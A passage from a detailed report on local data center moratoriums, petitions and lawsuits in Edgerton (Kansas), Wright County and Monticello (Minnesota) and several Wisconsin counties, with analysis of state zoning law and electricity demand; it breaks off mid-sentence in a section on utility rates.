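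On June 1, Johnson proposed a six-month moratorium in Gardner so the city could find neutral research and consider new rules. Nobody seconded the motion, so the council did not vote on it. The city had no rules specifically for data centers, but its staff were already studying the subject. Council Vice President Kacy Deaton saw no benefit in a pause and said the city could still demand more from the next developer. That may be true if the next project needs the council's approval or its money, but a company would need neither if the zoning on its site already allowed its building, as it did for DAMAC.

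Council President Mark Baldwin regretted how the city had treated Beale and said it made Gardner seem unwilling to work with developers. He and another member had heard similar concerns from business owners. Refusing incentives may therefore hurt a city's reputation with businesses, as Tenaska said a moratorium would.

### The petition and the lawsuits

Opponents in Edgerton also petitioned for an ordinance that would classify data centers as "industrial nuisances" and bar them from the city. Schmidt and Kim Twente, an Edgerton resident, helped circulate the petition. It collected 208 signatures, which the county election office confirmed were valid. On July 23, a week after the DAMAC appeal, the council declined to adopt the ordinance and approved a lawsuit to keep it off the ballot.

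The city sued Schmidt, Twente and Twente's nonprofit on August 4. It argued that the ordinance was a zoning restriction and therefore administrative, which would put it outside the state's initiative law. Luckman said state law required the city to name people with an interest in the case, and that the city was not seeking damages from them. Schmidt called the suit retaliation. Her video of Luckman serving the two women with court papers at a council meeting drew more than 2.2 million views, according to the Johnson County Post's *Edgerton sues residents over petition seeking to block data centers* (2026).

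On September 3, Judge Stephanie Goodenow dismissed the city's suit. She ruled that the suit violated the residents' rights under the Kansas Public Speech Protection Act, which protects people from lawsuits meant to silence public participation. The city said it respected the decision but still believed that the ordinance exceeded its authority and exposed it to severe legal and financial liability.

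The ruling did not put the ordinance on the ballot. Twente's husband, Eric, had filed a separate suit against the city clerk to force a vote, but the hearing was set for late September, after the September 19 deadline for the November ballot. His lawyer asked the court to move the hearing to September 18, according to the Johnson County Post's *Judge dismisses Edgerton’s lawsuit against residents who filed anti-data center petition* (2026).

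The outcome of that suit is unclear, and Edgerton is not among the Kansas cities known to have passed a ban in November. Two cities that did pass bans, Emporia and El Dorado, had also gone to court over their residents' petitions, Techstrong.it reported.

Meanwhile, the planning commission approved DAMAC's final plat on September 8 and the council approved it on September 24, according to the City of Edgerton. DAMAC had planned to start construction in the summer and open in 2027. It is not clear whether work had begun by early December, or whether the city's code rewrite will change the rules for data centers. If Edgerton's voters eventually pass a ban, its effect on DAMAC may depend on how much the company has built by then.

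## Wright County, Minnesota: an emergency moratorium that stops at the city limits

Wright County is northwest of Minneapolis. On May 19, 2026, the day Otoe County suspended its permits, the Wright County board voted unanimously to halt data center applications in the county's 18 townships for up to a year. No developer appears to have applied to build in the townships, so the county had a chance to write its rules before receiving an application, which Edgerton missed. But the dispute that filled local meetings was over proposals in the city of Monticello, which the moratorium did not cover.

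### The vote on May 19

Commissioner Kirby Moynagh had raised the idea a couple of weeks earlier. He wanted suitable setbacks in place in case a developer chose one of the townships, and the county to be "proactive instead of reactive," according to local radio station KRWC's report *Wright County Board Approves Data Center Moratorium*. All fourteen people who spoke at the public hearing supported the moratorium. Their concerns included water and electricity use, noise, light and the risk to aquifers.

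County Ordinance 26-2 gives the board up to a year to study data centers and adopt rules on when, where and how companies may build them. KRWC reports that the ordinance halts applications, but the county told residents before the vote that it would cover approvals and construction. The difference would matter only to a developer who already had an application or a permit. News coverage does not include the ordinance's definition of a data center or any exemptions, so it is unclear whether a small server building would count.

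Unlike Dane County's moratorium in Wisconsin, Wright County's also covers townships that do their own planning and zoning. Minnesota towns may have their own zoning codes, but Minnesota Statutes section 394.33 bars them from enforcing rules less restrictive than the county's. A township therefore probably could not approve a data center on its own during the moratorium.

Board chair Darek Vetsch warned the audience not to mistake the moratorium for a ban. He said the county could not prohibit data centers outright under state and federal law, so its new ordinance would have to allow them under the right conditions. If the county tried to ban them, Vetsch said, "we will get litigated and we will lose."

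### Interim zoning in Minnesota

The word "emergency" comes from state law and makes the decision sound more dramatic than it was. The Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *394.34 Interim Zoning* lets a county board adopt a temporary zoning ordinance "as an emergency measure" to protect public health, safety and general welfare. The board can do this without a pending application, as long as the county intends in good faith to study the subject within a reasonable time. Wright County could meet that condition in May, although it did not set up a study group until June.

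Cities have a separate, longer law. The table compares the county law with the 2023 edition of the city law, the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *462.355 Adopt, Amend Comprehensive Plan; Interim Ordinance*.

| | County | City |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a moratorium | The county is studying the issue, intends in good faith to study it, or has held or is holding a hearing on its plan or zoning rules | The city is studying the issue, has authorized a study, or has held or scheduled a hearing on its plan or zoning rules |
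| Maximum first term | One year | One year |
| Extension | One more year, with no special grounds required | Only on specific grounds, after a hearing and written findings |
| Applications already filed | No specific protection | The moratorium cannot extend the permit deadline |
| Subdivisions with preliminary approval | No specific protection | The moratorium cannot stop or delay them |

Both laws also allow a moratorium in some cases where a city annexes land that has no zoning.

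A city can usually extend its moratorium only if it is waiting for a legally required review or other process. The extension can last up to 120 days after that process ends. A city that had no comprehensive plan when it adopted the moratorium can get up to another year. Areas near municipal airports have their own rule.

If Wright County's moratorium took effect on the day of the vote, the board could renew it once and keep it in force until May 2028. That is much longer than the 90 days Leavenworth County first allowed itself, and it makes an accidental gap between the end of the moratorium and the start of the new rules less likely.

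The permit deadline in the table comes from section 15.99, which generally gives a local government 60 days to decide a zoning application and treats a missed deadline as approval. The government can usually extend the deadline by 60 days by notifying the applicant. Section 15.99 also applies to counties, so Wright County would be unwise to ignore an application that arrived before May 19, even though the county moratorium law does not mention earlier applicants.

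The county law is also vaguer about what a moratorium can do. A city may "regulate, restrict, or prohibit" a use, while a county may "classify and regulate" uses. A developer could argue that the county wording does not allow a county to refuse every application. That argument seems weak, since a temporary halt is a normal reason to adopt interim zoning.

### A workgroup of 14

On June 16 the board approved an advisory workgroup to help write the permanent rules. KRWC's *Residents Sought to Serve on Wright County Data Center Moratorium Workgroup* (2026) lists its planned membership:

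- Vetsch and Moynagh from the county board
- Charlie Borrell and Randy Wilson from the planning commission
- two township supervisors
- one representative of a local utility
- one local expert on water resources
- two representatives of the data center industry
- four community members

The mix gives the county access to technical knowledge that Leavenworth County's board members said they lacked. It also lets the industry take part while the county drafts the rules, though with only two of the 14 seats. The township supervisors have an interest because the moratorium overrides local zoning in some of their communities.

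The county asked workgroup applicants to explain their views on data centers and planned to appoint members on July 21. The workgroup would meet for about 90 minutes at 9 a.m. on the fourth Tuesday of each month. If it began on July 28 and kept to that schedule, it would have met five times by early December, for about seven and a half hours in all. It could meet five more times before the moratorium's first year ends.

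That is not much time to draft a technical ordinance, so county staff will probably do most of the writing. Ingstad Media's *Wright County Recruiting Residents for Data Center Workgroup* says the workgroup is supposed to help prepare an ordinance for the board's approval. Its advice does not bind the board. There appears to be no public record of any recommendations by early December 2026.

### The moratorium that Monticello could not use

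Before the May vote, social media posts described the county's hearing as a way to delay a data center in Monticello. The county issued a press release and posted a correction on its website, Facebook and X. It explained that the moratorium would not affect the Monticello project because cities have their own zoning authority, according to Ingstad Media's *Wright County Officials Offer Clarification on Data Center Moratorium*.

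The week before the vote, Andrew Sopher, a Monticello homeowner and one of the opponents, pointed out that the pause would apply only outside the city limits, as FOX 9's *Data center moratorium considered in Wright County as Monticello residents push back* reported. He accepted that data centers are necessary but questioned where they were going and how they were being governed.

The city limits can move, however. According to the City of Monticello's *Environmental Reviews*, the largest proposed site is in the Monticello Orderly Annexation Area, which is land outside the city that Monticello and a neighboring township have agreed the city may absorb. In late November, Monticello was still negotiating an annexation agreement with the developer, so at least part of the site was apparently township land.

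The county's correction was still sound, because the developer was seeking approval from the city and planned to build on land the city would annex. But if the annexation fell through, the county's moratorium might apply to the project, depending on who controls zoning in the annexation area in the meantime.

### Two proposals in Monticello

The City of Monticello's *Frequently Asked Questions* says developers are interested in Monticello because it has open land within reach of both the Twin Cities and St. Cloud, and a nuclear power plant with transmission lines.

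The larger proposal comes from Monticello Tech, whose developer is Nick Frattalone, and would cover about 550 acres south of 85th Street and east of Highway 25. The city's environmental review studied a 3-million-square-foot data center there, and also a 5-million-square-foot light industrial development, according to the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy's *Legal updates on MCEA's data center cases*. At the usual 0.5 to 1.5 acres per megawatt, a site that size would suit a data center of roughly 370 to 1,100 MW.

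Scannell Properties has proposed a smaller campus of four buildings, each about 320,000 square feet, on 106 acres between an industrial park and the Bertram Chain of Lakes Regional Park. According to a sales brochure cited in Data Center Map's *Scannell Technology Park*, the site could have 150 MW available by 2027, which would make it hyperscale too. Data Center Map still lists the project as planned, but its current status is unclear. In May, FOX 9 reported that the companies behind the Monticello proposals were still unidentified. FOX 9 was probably referring to the technology companies that would use the sites, since the city had already named Monticello Tech.

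### The city's own rules

Monticello spent most of a year writing a data center ordinance, which the city council adopted 4 to 1 in April 2026, with Charlotte Gabler opposed. The ordinance creates a special zoning district for data centers, and a developer must persuade the city to rezone its land into that district before building.

Rezoning is a legislative decision, so the city has wide discretion to refuse it. Trottier (2026), writing for the city in *Data Center Ordinance Update #6*, explained that developers have no guaranteed right to build. A project must also meet standards for height, noise, lighting and other features unless the developer gets a variance, a formal exception. Wright County could copy this approach. It would allow data centers under some conditions, as Vetsch thought the law required, but leave the board much freer to reject a particular project than a list of permitted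 uses would.

Many residents had wanted a moratorium instead. Mayor Lloyd Hilgart replied that the city had already had "a moratorium by default," because it had refused to accept applications for nine or ten months while it worked on the ordinance, according to KRWC's *Monticello City Council Approves Ordinance Providing Guidelines for Potential Data Center Development*. He was right about the delay, but the city had not gone through the usual legal steps, so a developer could have challenged the refusal more easily than an interim ordinance that followed state law. As of February, the city had received only concept proposals, so the question may never have come up.

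Residents did win larger setbacks. Their petition, *Stop the Monticello Data Centers*, objected that the draft required only 200 feet between a data center and residential areas. Just before the vote, council member Kip Christianson proposed 300 feet for a fully screened site and 700 feet for one without screening, and the council agreed. Opponents also feared noise, light, construction traffic, heavy water and electricity use, and lower property values. Several told the council they did not want to be test subjects for a kind of development with unknown long-term effects.

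On cost, Hilgart replied that state law makes data centers pay for the electrical infrastructure they require. He also said their new power would have to be carbon-free. Council member Tracy Hinz, who moved to approve the ordinance, said Monticello needed a more diverse tax base and that her vote was not about any one project. The city accepts that data centers provide fewer permanent jobs per acre than other industries, so the argument for them depends more on taxes and construction work.

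Unlike residents of several Kansas cities, opponents in Monticello could not try to put the issue on the ballot. The city says Minnesota law does not allow a public vote on zoning decisions. They could still vote for mayor, and in November Hilgart kept his seat by 40 votes. His challenger, Monica Primeau, lives across the street from the Monticello Tech site. She told MPR News (*Monticello postpones vote on hyperscale data center*, 2026) that she opposes hyperscale data centers 300 feet from homes, but not data centers in general.

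### A decision put off until December 17

On November 30, the city council was due to vote on three approvals for the Monticello Tech campus: a rezoning, a conditional use permit and a preliminary plat dividing the land into lots. About 80 people filled the room, many with signs opposing the project. The council postponed the vote because city officials wanted more time to finish the annexation agreement and study a letter from the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, a nonprofit that brings environmental lawsuits.

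Under the proposed agreements, the developer would pay an estimated $83 million to extend water and sewer lines and improve roads, and cover any overruns. The city expects at least $1.1 million a year in property taxes from the project. Floyd DeBoer, who lives about a mile from the site, still saw nothing positive in it for the town.

The environmental group has been in court with the city since February, a month after the council adopted the project's environmental review. It argues that the review did not adequately assess water use, air quality, greenhouse gases and local energy demand, according to Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy's *Ensuring data center development follows Minnesota law*. Luke Norquist, one of its lawyers, told MPR News that the developer's later applications also call for more electricity than the review estimated. He said the finished campus might use more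 electricity than all of Minneapolis. If the gap is as large as he claims, the council would be relying on a review of a substantially different project.

A Wright County judge was scheduled to hear arguments on December 1, but Norquist did not expect an immediate ruling. The council plans to meet again on December 17 and will probably vote then. If the council approves the preliminary plat, it will be harder to reverse that decision later, because a city moratorium cannot stop a subdivision that already has preliminary approval.

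### Other Minnesota pauses

Eagan had adopted the state's first moratorium in February. More local governments followed, before and after Wright County:

- **Carver, April 6:** The city council unanimously approved a one-year moratorium with no project pending, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers*. It can end the pause early.
- **Elko New Market, May:** The City of Elko New Market's *Interim Ordinance Data Centers* relies on the city law and cites electricity, water, light and noise as reasons for a study.
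- **Inver Grove Heights, June 26:** The city council voted 3 to 2 for a one-year moratorium while a developer was seeking approval for a project.
- **Carlton County, August 24:** The county board unanimously approved a one-year moratorium for its townships after a local group, The Land Stewards, requested one, KAXE's *Carlton County approves 1-year data center moratorium* (2026) reported. The county was already updating its comprehensive plan.
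- **Brown County, November 17:** This county in southern Minnesota adopted a one-year moratorium for its unincorporated area, according to The Journal's *One year data center moratorium established* (2026).

Minneapolis adopted a six-month moratorium on most new data centers. On November 12, the city council passed new zoning rules to replace it, but the mayor vetoed them and the council let the veto stand, according to the City of Minneapolis. The council is due to vote on a new version on December 17.

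Inver Grove Heights took the greatest legal risk of the group. QLevr, a Florida company, wanted to build a 54,000-square-foot data center there and had threatened to sue if the city put its project on hold, according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights approves one-year moratorium on data centers*. Council member Tony Scales voted for the pause after residents said they would stand by the city, many of them willing to see tax money spent on legal fees. The council also postponed the site plan, but under state law the moratorium could not extend the permit deadline for an application QLevr had already filed. The night before the vote, residents gave the state a petition for an environmental review with more than 700 signatures. The petition alone could pause the project for up to 30 days.

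## Dane County, Wisconsin: an 18-month pause on hyperscale projects

Dane County, in southern Wisconsin, includes Madison, the state capital, and the farm towns around it. On June 4, 2026, its board approved an 18-month pause on permits for hyperscale data centers in the towns where the county controls zoning. The county's lawyers had at first advised that Wisconsin law prohibits county moratoriums, but they changed their minds after a smaller county adopted one. Wright County could rely on a Minnesota law that expressly allows them.

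### The $12 billion proposal in DeForest

The county took up the subject in the fall of 2025 because QTS Data Centers, a Virginia company, wanted to build a $12 billion campus on 1,600 acres in the town of Vienna. QTS wanted the neighboring village of DeForest to annex the land. At the usual density, a site that size could hold more than 1,000 MW of data center capacity.

DeForest, a village of about 12,000, negotiated unusually good terms with QTS. *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026) describes a January 2026 draft agreement that guaranteed a taxable value of at least $1.2 billion. That would bring the village, schools and other public bodies an estimated $12 million a year in property taxes. QTS would also pay tens of millions of dollars toward the Yahara River, affordable housing and other needs, and the agreement included protections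 for neighbors and electricity customers. Tyler Byrnes, a researcher at the nonpartisan Wisconsin Policy Forum, said other data center agreements lacked such terms.

The project failed despite the offer. Village staff had been meeting with QTS and the utility Alliant Energy since March 2025, seven months before they told the public. About three weeks after DeForest announced the agreement, the news organization Wisconsin Watch reported that the village and several other communities had worked on data center proposals in secret. The next day, village officials said the project was "no longer viable."

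The secrecy clearly hurt, although some opponents would have rejected any data center and Kertscher also blames misinformation. Private talks may have helped the village get a better deal, but residents had little reason to trust terms they saw only after months of negotiation. Jon Cannon of the Nebraska county officials' association had warned developers about the same problem.

### A committee instead of a moratorium

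County board chair Patrick Miles first wanted a moratorium in the fall of 2025, according to Pittman, who covered the issue for the Madison newspaper Isthmus. Miles dropped the idea after county lawyers said state law "explicitly" prohibited it.

The board created an advisory committee instead. Dane County's *County Board Chair Proposes Creation of an Advisory Committee on Data Centers* (2025) describes a plan for 11 members: representatives of towns, cities and villages, experts on energy and the environment, and members of the public with relevant knowledge. Within a year, they would report their findings on power and water use, farmland, taxes and jobs, and on how local governments could review proposals consistently. *Wisconsin’s Local Government Response to Hyper Scale Data Centers* (2026), by the law firm Boardman Clark, reports 13 members, so the county may have added two seats.

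When the committee first met in February 2026, the county board already had a background report with policy recommendations from November 2025, *An Overview of Hyperscale Data Centers in Wisconsin* (Hansen, 2025). By their May 12 meeting, the members had heard presentations on data center basics, zoning and farmland preservation, but had not yet scheduled their discussions of water, energy, economics or relations between local governments. Miles now expected them to finish in May 2027, at least three months later than planned.

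That is too late for Madison, whose own 12-month moratorium expires in January 2027. City planners had hoped to learn from the county committee, according to In Business Madison's *Regulating data centers is front and center in Madison*, but had to draft their rules without its findings. The city's proposal would cap data centers at 75,000 square feet and keep them out of residential zones, as reported in The Madison Focal's *Madison Proposes Ban on Hyperscale Data Centers as Moratorium Nears End* (2026).

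### How RES-039 passed

At the May 12 meeting, the advisory committee discussed the moratorium that Manitowoc County had just adopted. Miles asked Dane County's lawyers to reread the state law, this time alongside Manitowoc's text. They concluded that Dane County could adopt a moratorium too.

The board introduced the resolution, 2026 RES-039, on May 15. The first version would have barred the county for 18 months from accepting applications or issuing zoning permits for any data center. It cited possible harm to health and safety, public services, property values and farmland, according to Dane County. It also found that data centers were inconsistent with the county's comprehensive plan and zoning ordinance.

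The board's Zoning and Land Regulation Committee narrowed the moratorium to hyperscale data centers and approved it unanimously, almost certainly on Tuesday, May 26. The county scheduled the meeting for that day, and WisPolitics' *Data center moratoriums on the rise* gives the same date for the vote. Pittman gives May 25, but that was Memorial Day.

The full 37-member board approved the narrower version on June 4. Neither the county's announcement (Dane County, 2026) nor news reports gave a vote count. County Executive Melissa Agard then signed the resolution, WisPolitics reported. Agard had reservations and warned the county not to discourage responsible development or create unnecessary barriers to innovation.

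If the 18 months began on June 4, the moratorium will end on December 4, 2027. The county would then have about six or seven months after the committee finishes to turn its findings into zoning rules. Leavenworth County took 203 days to write its rules, so Dane County's 18-month schedule is tighter than it sounds.

Wade Goodsell of Wisconsin Manufacturers & Commerce, the state's main business lobby, opposed any slowdown. Like Tenaska in Nebraska, he warned that a moratorium sends businesses the wrong message. Miles answered that 18 months was a reasonable time to learn the pros and cons, and that pressure to decide quickly was one reason people distrusted these projects. DeForest's experience supports Miles's point about distrust, although residents there objected more to secrecy than to speed.

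The data center industry was less hostile than Goodsell. Tricia Braun, who directs the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, does not favor moratoriums but understood why a community might want time to decide what kind of data center would suit it. She thought a pause was useful if officials spent it on research or new rules, and harmful if they only wanted to stop development (Charniak, 2026, *Brown County committee tables data center discussion, community still pushing for action*). Dane County meets that standard fairly easily, because its committee had started work three months before the board introduced the moratorium.

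### What state law forbids

Section 59.69 of the Wisconsin statutes bars county boards from enacting a "development moratorium" but does not limit any authority counties have to impose other kinds of moratorium. The legality of RES-039 therefore depends heavily on what "development moratorium" means.

In section 66.1002, the Wisconsin Legislature defines a development moratorium narrowly, as a halt on rezoning land or on approving subdivisions and other land divisions. The definition does not mention zoning permits, which RES-039 suspends. Cities, villages and towns may enact development moratoriums, but only under strict conditions.

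| | Counties | Cities, villages and towns |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on rezonings and land divisions | Prohibited | Up to 12 months, with one extension of up to 6 months |
| Evidence needed for that pause | Not applicable | A written report from an engineer or, for a health or safety threat, from an engineer or public health professional |
| Public hearing on that pause | Not applicable | At least one, with 30 days' notice |
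| Pause on zoning permits only | Not prohibited, but no statute clearly grants the power | Not covered by these limits, and the power is also uncertain |

A company that bought 300 acres of farmland in one of the covered towns would probably need the county to rezone the land and might need to divide it into lots. It would then need a zoning permit before it could build. During the moratorium, the county must keep processing rezoning and land division requests, though the board can still vote against the rezoning. The county can refuse to accept an application for the zoning permit until December 2027.

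The moratorium therefore matters most on land where the zoning might already allow a data center, and there may not be much of it. If data centers are inconsistent with the county's zoning ordinance, as stated in the resolution, most developers would need a rezoning first, and the board could turn them down without a moratorium. RES-039 would then mainly protect the county from a developer who claimed that a data center fit an existing category, as DAMAC's warehouse did in Edgerton. It also gives developers notice not to expect a quick permit.

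### How well the moratorium would hold up in court

Manitowoc County's moratorium includes a statement that it should not be read as a development moratorium. Richard Loeza, an analyst at the state's Legislative Reference Bureau, pointed to that wording when WIXX, a Green Bay radio station, asked how the county had avoided the state ban. The statement does little by itself, since a county cannot avoid a state law by relabeling what it has done. The better argument is that a halt on zoning permits falls outside the statutory definition of a development moratorium.

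The county has the stronger argument, because legislators wrote a specific definition and expressly left room for other moratoriums. A developer could answer that the effect is the same, since a company that cannot get a zoning permit cannot build even if the county rezones its land. Legislators presumably meant to stop counties from freezing development, and a judge might not accept that they left such an easy way around the ban.

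The source of the county's power to impose a moratorium is less clear. The statute preserves whatever authority counties have to adopt other moratoriums, but it does not create any. Brian Ohm, a retired professor of planning law at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reviewed the court cases in the Wisconsin Towns Association's *Exploring Local Moratoria in Wisconsin* (2020). In 1996 the state court of appeals said that cities arguably had an implied power to adopt moratoriums, but it did not decide the question. In 2008 it upheld a town's pause on land divisions under a general law on subdivisions. Neither case involved county zoning permits.

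The county's biggest mistake may have been using a resolution. Section 59.69 requires counties to exercise their zoning powers through an ordinance, which is a local law. Ohm had advised local governments to enact moratoriums by ordinance too, citing a 1995 case in which the state supreme court implied that a city's moratorium was valid if enacted that way. Manitowoc County used an ordinance that added a section to its county code. Sauk County, northwest of Dane, wrote its own 18-month moratorium as an amendment to its zoning code.

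Amending the zoning ordinance takes longer. The county must publish notice of a public hearing and notify the affected towns at least 10 days ahead. If most of those towns object, the zoning committee cannot recommend the amendment unless it changes the text. RES-039 passed 20 days after it was introduced. The county probably could have completed the longer process too, because the Dane County Towns Association had signaled support for a moratorium. The board could still reduce the risk by adopting the same pause as an ordinance.

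The moratorium may also leave developers a way to avoid stricter zoning rules. Section 66.10015 of the Wisconsin Statutes requires local governments to judge an application by the rules in force when they receive it. Ohm explained that if a project needs several approvals and the first application describes the whole project, the rules that apply to that application also apply to the later ones. A data center company could apply to divide its land, which the county is not allowed to pause, and describe the whole campus in that application. It could then claim a right to build under the old zoning rules even after the county adopted stricter ones. The county could reply that the moratorium was one of the rules in force when it received the application, but that argument might delay the project only until the moratorium expired.

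Nobody appears to have challenged RES-039 in court by early December 2026. State representative Shae Sortwell, who helped pass Manitowoc County's moratorium as a member of its board, doubted that anyone would sue over that one. He had talked with Cloverleaf Infrastructure, the company behind the Bluestem project in Kansas, and did not think it wanted to force a project on an unwilling community.

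Developers elsewhere have gone to court. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes a company's $100 million federal lawsuit arguing that Hill County, Texas, had no power to adopt its moratorium. The county rescinded the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the company dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer sued after spending more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center. The developer says it relied on a county permit confirming that the zoning allowed the project.

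Dane County shares part of Hill County's problem, because its authority is also open to dispute. Its position is safer than Chatham County's because no developer is known to hold a permit or have a pending application for a hyperscale data center in the covered towns. If a developer sued, the county's decision to use a resolution would probably be easier to challenge than the length or purpose of the pause.

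### Counting servers

RES-039 applies only to data centers with at least 5,000 servers and at least 10,000 square feet of floor space. These limits are simple to apply but can give odd results because they don't account for electricity use.

The moratorium covers a 15,000-square-foot building with 5,500 ordinary servers, which would need less than 3 MW at 500 watts each. A 60,000-square-foot building with 4,500 AI servers drawing 10 kilowatts each would fall outside the definition, although its servers would need 45 MW, about 16 times as much. A developer could therefore avoid the moratorium by using fewer, more powerful machines.

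The county's announcement does not specify whether several buildings on one campus count as a single data center. If they do not, a developer could split a large project into parts with fewer than 5,000 servers each. A megawatt limit for the whole site, which Ashwaubenon uses alongside floor area, would be harder to get around.

Miles told In Business Madison that the moratorium was not aimed at businesses, such as the medical software company Epic, that need a much smaller data center for their own operations. But the definition depends on size, not on who uses the servers, so a company's private data center in a covered town would have to wait if it crossed both thresholds.

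The county and Madison could also treat the same building differently. A 15,000-square-foot data center would be too big under the county's moratorium but well below the 75,000-square-foot cap proposed in the city.

### Twenty-six towns, and the annexation problem

The moratorium covers 26 towns. It does not apply to the county's eight cities, its 20 villages, or six towns with their own zoning: Berry, Blue Mounds, Bristol, Springfield, Sun Prairie and Westport. A 2016 state law written for Dane County lets towns withdraw from county zoning. Westport has adopted its own moratorium, and Miles has encouraged the other excluded communities to do the same.

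RES-039 probably would not have stopped the QTS project, even though Vienna, where QTS wanted to build, is not one of the towns that withdrew. Once the village of DeForest annexed the land, its zoning would have applied, and QTS would not have needed a county permit. Monticello, Minnesota, is trying to annex land for a data center in much the same way.

Town governments have good reason to worry about annexation, because they permanently lose the land and its tax base to the city or village. Pittman reported that Meta's data center in Beaver Dam, northeast of Dane County, also began on town land that the city later annexed. The county moratorium could make annexation more attractive, because a developer who cannot get a permit in a town may look for a willing village next door. Miles has a practical reason to appeal to cities and villages, since without their help the county can slow a project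 only if the developer keeps it in a town.

Cities and villages can still attract developers during the county's pause. Madison's planning director, Meagan Tuttle, confirmed in March that Cloverleaf was interested in a site on the city's far east side. Madison's proposed cap would rule out a campus on the scale of Cloverleaf's other projects.

### Manitowoc and Brown counties

Manitowoc County's moratorium, on Lake Michigan, protects much less land. Kevin Gannon, a Brown County board member, said it applied to only three towns. These are probably Mishicot, Two Creeks and Two Rivers, which, according to *Wisconsin Moratoria*, had petitioned for it. Dane's moratorium, by contrast, began with the board chair. Manitowoc also used an ordinance, which puts it in a somewhat stronger legal position.

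Brown County could not copy either of them because every city, village and town there does its own zoning. County board member Christopher Welch still asked for a moratorium that would last until the state adopted regulations. He wanted it to stop data center companies from buying land as well as getting permits, which would have gone well beyond what Dane County attempted.

On June 2, a committee of the Brown County board unanimously declined to pursue the request. David Hemery, the county's lawyer, said it was unclear whether the state law on moratoriums applied to data centers. *Brown County drops data center moratorium proposal* (Lin, 2026) describes an audience of about 80 that spilled into the hallway and 21 speakers who criticized the county. One of them, Green Bay school board member Jeannette Knill, suggested a resolution that would state the county's opposition without claiming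 any power to act.

Committee chair Norb Dantinne thought nothing the county did would have any effect. He was right about zoning, but Knill's proposal would have avoided that problem. Welch withdrew his request for a moratorium and agreed to join two colleagues in surveying local governments, with no deadline. One of them, Jim Pyle, had already spoken with several municipal officials and found none who wanted the county involved in their zoning.

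This left the decision to places such as Wrightstown, a village where Cloverleaf was interested in a data center of nearly 1,000 MW. Residents had repeatedly asked the village board for a moratorium. The village has clearer authority to adopt one than Dane County had, but it would need a report from an engineer or health professional to halt rezonings and land divisions.

Towns may have another option under a separate law that lets communities without a zoning ordinance impose temporary zoning for up to two years. Cassville, in the southwest of the state, may have relied on that law when it banned data centers for two years, which is longer than section 66.1002 allows for a development moratorium. In Vernon County, board member Wayde Lawler argued that town moratoriums were the safest legal route, according to Vernon Reporter's *Vernon County Considers Temporary Zoning to Stall Data Center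 Development*.

### The committee, the other counties and the Legislature by December

No findings or recommendations from Dane County's advisory committee appear to be public as of early December 2026, which is consistent with Miles's estimate of May 2027. The county also does not seem to have proposed any permanent zoning rules, so the moratorium still does little more than pause hyperscale projects.

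Other counties kept adopting pauses despite the legal uncertainty. Boardman Clark reported that by summer, Door, Green, Jefferson, Monroe, Oneida, Shawano and Winnebago counties had moratoriums of six to 18 months, and that many of the places that acted had no project pending. Chippewa County adopted a 12-month moratorium in August, and a committee in neighboring Eau Claire County voted to start work on one (Scherer 2026, *Eau Claire County Begins Work On Data Center Moratorium*). In the north, Vilas County's zoning committee approved a 12-month moratorium and sent it to the county board for a November 10 vote (Drew 2026, *Zoning committee approves 12-month data center moratorium*). The result of that vote is unclear.

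A court ruling against one of these moratoriums could also threaten the others, depending on the court's reasoning. A ruling that a county must use an ordinance would undermine Dane County's moratorium but not Manitowoc's, while a ruling that counties have no power to impose moratoriums would affect them all.

AB-1099, a state bill to halt all new data centers until Wisconsin adopted comprehensive standards, failed to advance in the last session. Another bill, aimed at secrecy agreements, passed a Senate committee 4 to 1 but never got a floor vote, according to Husch Blackwell's *The Data Center Reckoning Is Coming to Your State*. *How could lawmakers regulate data centers?* (Morales, 2026) covers a report the Wisconsin Policy Forum published in October on what lawmakers could do next.

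State senator Jamie Wall of Green Bay expects the Legislature to return to data centers early in the session that begins in January 2027. Wall and Sortwell both want statewide rules, but neither called for giving counties the power to adopt development moratoriums. They pointed out that cities, villages and towns already have that power. Dane County's moratorium will have almost a year left when the session opens, so a new law could still make it unnecessary or remove the exception it relies on.

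## What was claimed about power, water, noise and taxes

At hearings across the four states, residents worried about electric bills, wells, noise and tax breaks, and developers and officials gave much the same replies. The evidence supports those replies best on water and less well on state taxes. Hardly any data supports the warning that a pause drives investment away.

### How much electricity 1,000 MW is

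The Google proposal in Nebraska started at 1,000 MW. A data center that drew this much every hour of the year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours (1,000 MW × 8,760 hours), as much electricity as about 846,000 average American households. The average household used 863 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, or 10,356 a year, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*.

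Nebraska's roughly 905,000 residential customers used about 10.4 million megawatt-hours of electricity. A 1,000 MW data center running at full power all year would use 84 percent as much. Actual use would be somewhat lower, because developers usually quote peak demand and a data center does not run at its peak all year.

The Kansas Legislative Research Department puts the yearly consumption of existing data centers at 2.1 million megawatt-hours in Nebraska and 0.4 million in Kansas. At a steady 600 MW, Project Bluestem would use 2.5 times the Nebraska total and 13 times the Kansas total.

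### Whether other customers pay for it

The president of the Nebraska Farmers Union told the Kiowa County Press that people were upset about how "mega users" of electricity might affect existing public power customers. Supporters of LB 1261, the state's law on private power plants, replied that developers would pay for the new infrastructure.

The worry that data centers will raise other customers' electric bills has a sound basis. A utility that builds a power plant recovers the cost from its customers over decades. If a data center pays the ordinary industrial rate, which averages the cost of old and new plants, other customers may pay for part of a plant they did not need. They may also have to cover the remaining cost if the data center closes early or uses less power than its owner predicted.

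A large new customer can also lower bills by sharing the fixed costs of the existing grid. The Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, a conservative law group that opposes moratoriums, makes this argument but accepts that it depends on the grid having spare capacity. It calls the evidence on prices mixed.

Wisconsin probably does not have enough spare capacity for the projects now planned. The Wisconsin Policy Forum reported in *Data Centers May Change Wisconsin’s Utility Landscape* (2026) that the state's peak demand had fallen 2.6 percent since 2005, which would be a drop of around 400 MW. Schulz (2026) reported in *Can Wisconsin Recoup Billions In Data Center Tax Breaks?* that the Forum, in a later report, forecast a 5,300 MW rise in the peak between 2024 and 2030.

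Regulators have responded with special rates for very large customers. Kansas approved one for the utility Evergy in November 2025. It applies to new customers with a peak of at least 75 MW and to existing customers expanding by that much. The Kansas Corporation Commission's *KCC approves large load rate plan with consumer protections* (2025) lists the main terms:

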